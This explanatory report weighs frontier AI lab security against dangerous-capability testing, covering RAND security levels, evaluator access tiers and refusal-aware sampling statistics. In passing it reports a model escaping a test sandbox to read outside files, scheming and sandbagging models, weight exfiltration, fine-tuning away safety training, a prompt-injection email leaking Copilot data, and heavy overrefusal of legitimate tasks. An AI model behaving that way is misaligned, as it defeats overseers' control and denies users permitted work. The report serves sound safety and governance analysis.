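# Security and dangerous-capability evaluation in frontier AI labs: where they conflict and where they help each other

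## What labs test, what they protect and where the two meet

Frontier AI labs are companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models for abilities that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also guard the models, and much of what they know about them, against theft and leaks. The two jobs conflict because testers need people, access to the model and some freedom to report what they find, and a security team spends much of its time limiting those things. But a security team also has to decide how much protection a model needs, which it can hardly do without knowing what the model is capable of.

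### One test, from task to verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm or enable a person to do it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes these evaluations from propensity tests and safeguard tests. In propensity tests, evaluators look for deception or sabotage by the model itself. In safeguard tests, they attack the model's protections to see whether these hold. A capability evaluation is meant to measure the most the model could do for someone who had already got past those protections.

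Anthropic ran such a test in biology and chemistry on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the findings from the model's system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests at launch. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had reached CB-2, a level defined in its safety policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Testing that directly would mean starting work on a weapon, so testers need a stand-in task that draws on similar skills. Anthropic used two for Mythos 5.2, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants each. The participants worked with the model against a mark of 16 hours, and graders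 scored their reports.

How well a model does in such an exercise depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of it. Testers write better prompts, connect the model to tools, fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or remove its tendency to refuse requests. In the biology exercise, the participants did part of this work themselves, since experts know what to ask. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to product surfaces and tools rather than the model. Bad tools lower a score and can produce a false negative, a result that misses a dangerous capability the model has.

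The results were mixed. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task, and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth task, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what they could have done alone. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days; the equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but a poor judge of what is new or technically important, and it placed the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the lab knows what higher number would have reversed it. The complaint is fair, because the decision depends on how much weight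 the lab gives to the estimated time saved, which rose by more than three quarters, and to feasibility, which stayed low.

Refusals also make capabilities harder to test. Labs train their models to decline harmful requests, but a model's refusal to explain a synthesis doesn't show whether it could explain it. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version that the lab has trained to comply rather than refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using one to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows what happens without such a version. Evaluators who ran a set of long tasks on the public model Claude Fable 5 reported that it refused about 35 percent of them. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology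 and passed the work to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through, so some of the results came from two models.

A helpful-only score is also the closest thing to an estimate of the capabilities a thief would gain by stealing the model, since the thief could run it without the lab's filters or monitoring. Security teams care more about this second use.

### What a lab protects

Labs' first priority is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, argues that weights deserve this priority because training a leading model takes data, research and a great deal of computing, all of which a thief with the weights avoids. RAND cites Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* for training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's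 GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Size helps the defender, because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes and are awkward to copy out unnoticed.

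Algorithmic insights are a lab's knowledge of how to build and train models, including the architecture, the training methods and the tricks that save computing. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and many engineers need to know it to do their work. RAND left this knowledge out of its study partly because it is so much harder to secure than model weights. As a result, a lab can score well on RAND's scale and still leak its methods.

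Labs also protect test material, including questions, answer keys and transcripts of the model's output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that detailed transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Evaluators have secrets too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

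Labs also guard their results, because a finding that a model can write a certain kind of attack, or that a certain phrasing gets past its filter, is useful to people who want to misuse the model. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, favours disclosure but concedes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security through obscurity.

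### RAND's security levels

Much of the current vocabulary for protecting weights comes from the same RAND study. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights or closer to them, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as unpatched software, guessed passwords or a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Others are bribery, extortion, job candidates planted by a rival, armed break-in and military takeover. A few apply only to AI, such as model distillation, in which an attacker without access to the weights trains a copy on the model's answers.

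The researchers sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked experts to score how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors was for each class. The experts rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for any attacker below the level of a state-backed operation. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one class of attacker, which a system at that level can likely stop.

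| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, tight limits on who has access, an insider-threat programme |
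| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND offered the levels for calibration, not as a compliance standard, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously slow the most capable states. A promise of "SL4" therefore implies more precision than expert opinion supports.

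They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number, which includes testers, falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's answer to the disagreement was that most work with a model does not require reading the weights, so a lab can put a restrictive interface between the people and the file.

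Several items in RAND's benchmarks affect testing, although RAND wrote them to prevent theft. At SL3, a lab avoids interactions with the model that bypass monitoring or constraints, and it limits how many queries one set of credentials can make. Sampling a helpful-only model thousands of times for an evaluation conflicts with both rules. A lab that adopts them needs an exception for its testers and has to protect that exception from misuse.

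Some people work on both testing and security. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study, is chief executive of Irregular, which Hurel and colleagues list among the outside evaluators of models' cyber abilities.

### Who tests, and how much they see

Inside testers are the lab's own employees. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Employees can usually access more versions of a model than outside testers can, and they can ask colleagues what went into the training data. Outside testers are government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and firms. They bring independence and methods the lab may lack, but they see only what the lab chooses to show them.

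For a long time, nobody had standard terms for levels of access to a model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each specifying how deep the access to the model is, how much information comes with it and how long it lasts.

AL1, or black-box access, lets an evaluator send prompts and read answers. It also includes helpful-only versions of the model, checkpoints (saved states from different points in training), the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and the option to turn off the classifiers (separate filters that screen prompts and replies). The lab tells the evaluator which hazardous topics the training data covered, what standing instructions the model receives and how well its filters perform. It only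 has to make assertions about its own tests, without supporting evidence. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.

AL2 is grey-box access. The evaluator can now fine-tune the model on data they choose and read its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. The evaluator can use these to estimate directly how often the model would give a dangerous answer, whereas a black-box tester has to draw many samples and count. The lab also describes in detail how it ran its internal evaluations.

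At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator can work with the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would change the output). The lab also shares its full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and the thresholds at which its filters trigger. The evaluator still doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the model can stay on the lab's servers behind an interface. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

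The labels do not yet have fixed meanings. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but move the model's raw reasoning and its standing instructions up to AL2, and they count full access to the weights as part of AL3. A statement that a lab "gave AL1 access" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which definition it uses. The terms here follow Charnock and colleagues.

Real arrangements do not fit neatly into one level either. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access, half the time AL1 calls for. It worked through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending queries to a model on the lab's servers, and could see the model's reasoning. METR fared better on information. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and METR based its assessment mainly on these.

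### From training to release

The weights of a new model can be stolen from the start of training, and they become worth stealing before there is a finished model to test. METR pointed out that training a model is less reversible than any later step. A lab can withdraw a model from its customers, but the trained weights remain on disk and can still be stolen. The lab must therefore choose protections for a model it has not yet tested, based on forecasts and tests of the previous model. Sometimes those tests give the lab useful warning about the next model. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

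Each checkpoint a lab saves during training is another copy of the weights. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one of 38 attack vectors. Testers need to query these checkpoints for early testing. If the security team confines the checkpoints to a few machines, testers have to wait or work with less access.

The test environment also has to contain the model being tested. Labs test hacking ability in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During outside testing, a partner of Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. This was both a test result and a security incident, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

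The next stage is internal deployment, the lab's use of the model in its own work. "Pre-deployment testing" usually means testing before public release, and in January 2025 METR observed that the labs' safety policies, and its own past work, had focused on such tests. It argued that testing only then is too late, because an employee can misuse the model before release, and the model can sabotage research or try to copy its weights out of the company. METR asked labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. A lab can use the results to decide which staff get the model and how closely to monitor it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process for this stage.

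A model can do substantial work in internal use before its release. Before Mythos 5.2 went on sale, it had already helped engineers with software migrations that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls otherwise infeasible. Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, describes staff who think certain models are too powerful ever to release, though this is evidence of their fears rather than a measurement of the danger. A lab that tests models only when preparing to release them would leave such models untested.

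Most outside testers start shortly before release. The lab's security decisions affect testing most directly at this stage, because the lab chooses the version, the interface and the number of days. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 through an API, with some information from Anthropic. It dated its observations 23 September and published them with the release on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. Anthropic's own evaluations of Mythos 5.1, however, used the final snapshot unless it noted otherwise. A model can change a good deal in seven weeks, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version an evaluator receives may differ too much from the one the public gets.

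Labs then use these results to decide whether and how to release the model. They compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of measured ability at which their own policies require stronger protection, and choose who may use the model and with which filters. In April 2026 Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. It released later models in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users and has looser ones. After Fable 5.1 showed greater cyber ability than its predecessors, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on its filters and accepted that they would block some harmless work.

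These measures protect against misuse by customers. Fable and Mythos share identical weights, so a thief who copied the public model would also have the restricted one, whatever the filter settings. The lab's only defense against such a thief is the kind of security that RAND's scale measures.

Testing continues after release, largely by researchers who have no special arrangement with the lab and use the public product, with its refusals and data-retention rules. Some labs have let customers fine-tune models or read log-probabilities, which gives these researchers a little of what AL2 offers. Attackers get the same access and can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

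## Three views on whether security and testing conflict

Access that helps a tester can also help an attacker, but people who accept this disagree about what a lab should do. Some want labs to keep access narrow, because nobody can undo a theft. Others want evaluators to see much more of the model, because a lab can't guard against a danger that nobody has found. Still others think most of the conflict comes from poorly designed access arrangements, and that better ones would let labs give more access without taking more risk. These views don't divide people into neat groups, and some of the best evidence for each comes from people who don't hold it.

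### The case for narrow access

1. Nobody can recall stolen weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, make the point about models that developers publish for download: people can pass copies around the world indefinitely, and the developer has no way to retract them. A stolen copy is just as permanent.
2. A thief can remove the safeguards. RAND describes the thief's gain as a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model. Hurel and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon Lermen and others, who used an efficient form of fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model from Meta.
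3. The attackers include states, and labs can't yet keep states out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run other people's attack tools.
4. Every added person or interface is a new way in. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the knowledge of how to build models, treat compartmentalisation as the central principle. A lab that follows it keeps complete knowledge in as few heads and on as few machines as it can.
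5. The lab's own staff can do most of the testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, internal teams know their systems deeply, and outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it.
6. Therefore a lab should give outside evaluators only what a particular test requires, through interfaces that keep the weights out of reach.

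Two organisations have stated something close to this conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI described a similar policy of letting outsiders use its most capable models through an API, so that it kept control of the weights and source code. Neither organisation wants to shut testers out. The Forum calls outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold, and says that access to a version with limited safety training may help. The strictest view on record is that of the experts in RAND's study who wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

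Most of those who supply the premises do not draw the conclusion. RAND advised labs in 2024 to give fewer people access to weights, but also to bring in outside red teams that imitate attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave each organisation to decide which insights to protect. Kembery and colleagues warn against both too much caution and too little.

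The argument that theft is permanent works best for the weights, which evaluators seldom need to hold, and it is a good reason to lock them up. It doesn't settle whether an evaluator may read the model's reasoning, study its activations or see the lab's own test reports.

A defender of narrow access can answer that knowledge is even harder to take back than a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an insight can leak through a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. An outside auditor is an awkward case, because an audit can require access to information that the lab keeps in separate compartments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, and at the second highest an auditor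 could examine any system, process or decision in the company. Even if a lab had divided its secrets so that no employee knew them all, this auditor would know them all.

This is a stronger argument for narrow access than any argument about the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the audit as well, so that different auditors examine different parts of the company. That helps, but someone still has to combine the auditors' results, and the most worrying findings may come from that combination.

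The claim that every added person is a new way in also leaves out how much risk each one adds. A lab already trusts its own staff with a great deal. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, one contributor guessed that a lab could give access to about one outsider for every five employees who have it without much increase in actual risk. This is a guess, and outsiders use laptops and offices that the lab doesn't control. But anyone who wants to exclude evaluators on these grounds also needs an estimate, and nobody has published a good one.

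It also matters who decides what the minimum access is. The Forum describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve assessors. An evaluator can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists, and a lab has commercial reasons, unrelated to security, to keep the minimum small. Labs can fairly reply that they bear part of the loss from a theft, but a thief with a dangerous model can also hurt people who never dealt with the lab.

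RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order came partly from a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. To avoid the difficulties of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, so outside researchers who might have found the next jailbreak lost access to the public model. The order concerned use of the models rather than testing, so it doesn't refute a need-to-know rule for evaluators, but it does show the harm in restricting access by nationality instead of by need.

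### The case for deep access

1. A lab can't guard against a danger that nobody has found. It chooses its filters, its monitoring and its release plans according to what it believes the model can do.
2. Shallow tests miss some dangers. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend), warns that a deceptive model which recognises a test could appear harmless there and behave differently in use.
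3. Deeper access would catch more of them. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need it, up to and including white-box access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.
4. A lab's own testers will overlook things. Brundage and colleagues blame groupthink, and pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.
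5. Secrecy hides faults from people who could report them. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the developers then dealt with them.
6. Therefore labs should give outside evaluators deeper access than they have now.

Apollo Research and IAPS both hold this conclusion. *Model access for third-parties* makes a related, broader argument that outside safety researchers should have roughly the same models as lab employees, and it expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. But it is mostly about using the models to speed up research, which doesn't require seeing their activations.

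Taken literally, the opening premise is too strong. A lab that can keep state attackers away from its weights protects them even if nobody knows what the model can do. The premise is much more plausible for harmful actions by the model itself and for misuse by customers, where a lab has to aim its filters at particular subjects.

Supporters of deep access reply that even someone whose main fear is theft has a practical reason to want good tests. Very strong security is expensive and gets in the way of work. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that state-proof security would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research. Labs therefore tend to add protection when a test result calls for it. If the tests miss a danger, the lab leaves the weights less secure than it would if it knew, which makes a damaging theft more likely.

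The argument from test-aware models is harder to assess. Apollo Research describes the worry as mainly about a model's propensities. The corresponding problem in capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. IAPS observes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. AL1 already includes access to that reasoning, so for now one of the best arguments for deeper access supports a fairly shallow level. IAPS replies that competition may push developers towards designs that no longer reason in readable language, in which case evaluators would have to look inside the model.

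Some of evaluators' complaints also concern shallow forms of access. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one contributor reported that Apollo Research had no access to Claude Fable without the filters that block work on AI research. Another, writing about METR, said that always having to test through Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". OpenAI did give METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions. A lab can switch off filters for one tester without moving the weights, so the fear of permanent theft is hardly an objection. However, somebody could steal the tester's credentials and use the unfiltered model.

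Apollo Research supports outside review of AI labs, though it concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any third party could learn. It argues that detecting scheming isn't central to building or selling a product, so no single lab has much reason to develop the skill, while an outside group can spread the effort over several developers. It adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice, because one cooperative lab isn't enough. Outside evaluators also depend on labs for access, so critics reasonably doubt how independent they are.

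The premise about secrecy also needs qualifying. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw that researchers at Aim Security Labs found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, which allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant leak private data. The case is good evidence for letting outsiders look for flaws, but weaker evidence for showing them a model's internals, because the flaw lay in how a finished product handled email. Publishing a flaw also carries a risk, because attackers can use the information until someone fixes it.

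Apollo Research would let an independent reviewer study a lab's sensitive internals and report only the conclusion. That meets much of the security objection, but everyone else has to trust the conclusion without being able to examine the evidence.

### Comparing a permanent theft with an undetected danger

Those who favour narrow access often treat the permanence of theft as decisive, because a lab can withdraw a model after discovering a danger it missed but can't undo the theft of its weights. That difference is real, but a missed danger can also cause irreversible harm. By the time the lab discovers it, a customer may have used the model to hurt people, or the model may have sabotaged work inside the company. Kembery and colleagues think mistakes in both directions could be hard to reverse, and they give a further reason for openness. If today's models are fairly safe and tomorrow's are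 not, now may be the best time to learn how to study them, and researchers who miss this opportunity can't get it back.

A stolen model also loses some of its value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could train an equivalent model two years after the theft with an eighth of the original computing. This limits the thief's commercial and strategic lead, but it is less reassuring if the model can help make a weapon, because the copy stays as capable as when it was stolen.

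A small calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let *d* be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability the lab doesn't know about, *q* the amount by which deeper access raises the chance of finding it, and *a* the chance that the lab then acts well enough to prevent the harm, *H*. Let *t* be the amount by which the same access raises the chance of theft, and *L* the harm a theft would do. Deeper access does more good than harm when

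*d* × *q* × *a* × *H* > *t* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 5 percent, deeper access raises the chance of detection by 20 percentage points, the lab acts well half the time, and the two harms are equally bad. The left side is then 0.5 percent of the harm, so the access is worth having only if it adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of theft, which is a demanding standard.

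But the two harms are connected. If the model's only possible dangerous ability is the hidden one, a theft does the public serious harm only when that ability exists. The factor *d* then belongs on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With the same invented figures, the access is worth having as long as it adds less than ten percentage points to the chance of theft, which is twenty times the earlier limit.

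The demanding standard applies to a model with known dangerous abilities, such as the cyber abilities that led Anthropic to restrict its first Mythos model, because a thief gains those abilities whether or not the model has other hidden ones. This is uncomfortable for supporters of deep access, because the models they most want to examine are also the most dangerous to expose. They can answer that a very capable model is also more likely to have further undiscovered abilities, and that a finding can lead the lab to tighten its security, which makes theft less likely. People who give extra weight to irreversible losses would have to do so for permanent harms on both sides.

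No one can fill in the real numbers. Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that research on access relied mostly on theoretical risks and benefits, for lack of data. Hurel and colleagues have since rated the risks of different kinds of access, but they call the ratings indicative, and ratings of high, medium or low can't be used in a calculation.

### The case for better design

1. Security teams and evaluators need the same account of threats. Both have to know who might attack, what the attacker could reach and what the model would let the attacker do. Hurel and colleagues drew theirs up with a RUSI taskforce that held three workshops in late 2025 and brought together lab staff, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists.
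2. Different kinds of access carry different risks, so a blanket restriction blocks safe tests along with dangerous ones. Hurel and colleagues want labs to fit the protection to the threat in each case.
3. Labs hold back partly because they haven't mapped these risks. By Hurel and colleagues' account, developers restrict access out of concern for security, and evaluators then lack the information to do their work.
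4. Other industries let outsiders examine secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential papers in a closed-off "clean room" and takes no part in decisions that the knowledge could taint.
5. Evaluators have secrets as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an arrangement has to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's unpublished test questions.
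6. Therefore good controls would let more testing happen without more risk, and most of the present conflict comes from the lack of them.

Hurel and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they describe secure access as the infrastructure that makes evaluation possible rather than a constraint on it. Brundage and colleagues ask for access that meets both the auditor's need for depth and the company's need for security. They would give auditors monitored devices or have them work on the lab's premises, and would hold them liable for leaks. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue for going beyond black-box tests and propose safeguards for doing so remotely.

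The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal to run its verified test on Claude Fable 5 fits the argument well. The stated obstacle was the risk to the foundation's test questions, and an arrangement that protected them would have removed it. Nobody was worried about the security of the model's weights.

In other cases, even supporters of the argument don't claim that good design removes the conflict. Hurel and colleagues accept that each deeper level of access allows more rigorous evaluation but also brings greater security risk, and they found some risk in every kind of access they examined. Good design can reduce this trade-off, but it can't be said to have removed it. No study has measured how much of the conflict comes from poor design.

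The clean team is an imperfect model too. It keeps one company's prices and plans from another during the months a merger takes. A frontier lab's secrets may stay dangerous for years, and the lab may face an intelligence service that can bribe or blackmail a member of the team. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this, since for their highest level of assurance they turn from company audits to arms-control treaty verification. In January 2026 they judged that their two highest levels weren't yet feasible, but that the lower of the two might become so in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. So far, developers have tried secure enclaves for evaluations only on small systems that weren't in production.

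Money is also an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level up $1 million or more. A frontier lab can afford that, but small evaluators can't afford much security of their own. If labs demand a lot of security from evaluators, the work may go to a few large firms.

The conflict is harder to resolve at the highest levels of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting insights from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect the tension between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because people share insights in their ordinary work. Such limits would also restrict the conversations an evaluator needs when they have to interview staff and ask follow-up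 questions, and a better interface to the model won't help much with that.

The best reply is that labs will need secure interfaces anyway. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects labs to rely less on trusting their employees and to build systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. A fine-tuning service that is safe for a possible spy on the staff to use is also fairly safe for an outside evaluator to use, so money spent on security would make outside testing cheaper. The commenter admits that such a service might still leak some secrets, but the argument gives a concrete reason to expect security and access to improve together, at least for work done through these interfaces.

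All this assumes that labs withhold access because they fear theft. They may also want to avoid delay, expense or an embarrassing result, and a secure room won't address those concerns. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies have the right incentives where responsible access conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the RUSI project, though Hurel and colleagues state that their views aren't necessarily Google's. Brundage and colleagues propose adopting a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor treats a company's refusal of access without adequate justification as evidence against it. That gives a lab a reason to accept good controls once they exist, but only where the audit's outcome matters to the company.

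On present evidence, the case for better design is most convincing for modest changes, such as giving vetted testers unfiltered versions of a model, protecting their questions, and using interfaces that never release the weights. It is least convincing where an evaluator has to understand how a whole lab works, because much of what the evaluator learns is then information the security team is trying to keep divided among different people.

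### What the three sides disagree about

Much of the dispute comes down to six questions.

- How much does deeper access reveal? Apollo Research expects a model's internals to expose things that a test-aware model would hide. A lab that prefers narrow access can answer that unfiltered versions, readable reasoning and more time would catch most of them at less risk.
- How much risk does access add? An evaluator may be one more user among a great many, or the only person outside the company who sees how everything fits together. The answer probably differs between someone who sends queries, someone who retrains the model and someone who reads the lab's internal reports.
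- Can technology remove the trade-off? Supporters of better design are on firm ground when they say that a tester can study a model without holding its weights. They have less to offer for secrets that an evaluator learns and remembers.
- Do test results set security requirements well? A lab that waits for a dangerous result before it protects the weights is relying on the test to have no false negatives. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. A lab could protect first and test afterwards, but it would then pay for security that some of its models don't need.
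- Are the tests themselves safe? Evaluators work with models that lack safeguards, and they sometimes give a model room to attack something. Supporters of deep access would rather see an escape in a sandbox than in a live network, while a security team may see the sandbox as one more place from which the model can get out.
- Who may know the results, and who may publish them? A detailed report lets other researchers check a finding and lets attackers use it. A bare verdict gives attackers little, but the public then has to trust the evaluator, and has to care who chose and paid that evaluator.

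## What deeper access reveals about a model

When a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluator has to work out whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Charnock and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who took up this problem in 2024, for the view that limited access makes outside evaluations less rigorous and less certain. Researchers have since compared different depths of access by experiment, and the benefit of deeper access depends on why the model failed. More attempts will usually reveal an ability that the model shows only now and then, but they may reveal nothing if training has suppressed the ability or the model underperforms on purpose.

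### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2 percent, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts has a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2 percent. An evaluator who can only query the model can therefore find a fairly rare ability by trying many times, if the lab allows enough queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits on a public model can prevent this.

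Now suppose the model refuses 99 times out of 100 and keeps its 2 percent success rate the rest of the time. Then *p* drops to 0.02 percent, and an evaluator who makes 200 attempts has a 96 percent chance of missing the ability. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 15,000 attempts, compared with about 150 on a version that doesn't refuse. A thief who had removed the refusals would succeed once in every 50 tries on average, so an evaluator who had tested only the refusing version would have badly underestimated what the thief had gained.

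The formula also overstates how much repeated attempts help, because real attempts aren't independent. The same problem, such as a missing tool or a model that deliberately fails, may hide the ability on every attempt. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, more attempts can't bring the risk of a miss below 5 percent.

Sometimes, though, an evaluator has already found most of what queries and tools can reveal. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 coding model from OpenAI, it let the model use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit it had used, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own software for running the model on long tasks seemed to do worse than METR's. Neither result rules out a hidden ability, but they make it less likely that METR missed one by giving the model too few tokens or inferior software.

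Token probabilities can save an evaluator many attempts, because multiplying them along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 60 percent, the answer will come up about 0.6 percent of the time. An evaluator who can only sample needs roughly 500 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can read the probabilities can calculate the 0.6 percent figure from a single pass.

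Reading the probabilities a model gives to possible answers works best for short answers that the evaluator knows in advance. There are too many ways to break into a network to list them all and add up their probabilities. Reading the probabilities also doesn't bypass a refusal, because a model that usually refuses will give the dangerous answer a low probability too.

### Refusals and buried knowledge

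*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing each model both with and without its safeguards, because a release decision needs both results. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be fit for release through a monitored interface but not as a download. In early 2025, the paper found that outside evaluators mostly tested only the version with safeguards.

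Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails," but the models in them still refused some requests. An evaluator who receives a supposedly unrestricted model should therefore measure how often it refuses before drawing conclusions from a low score.

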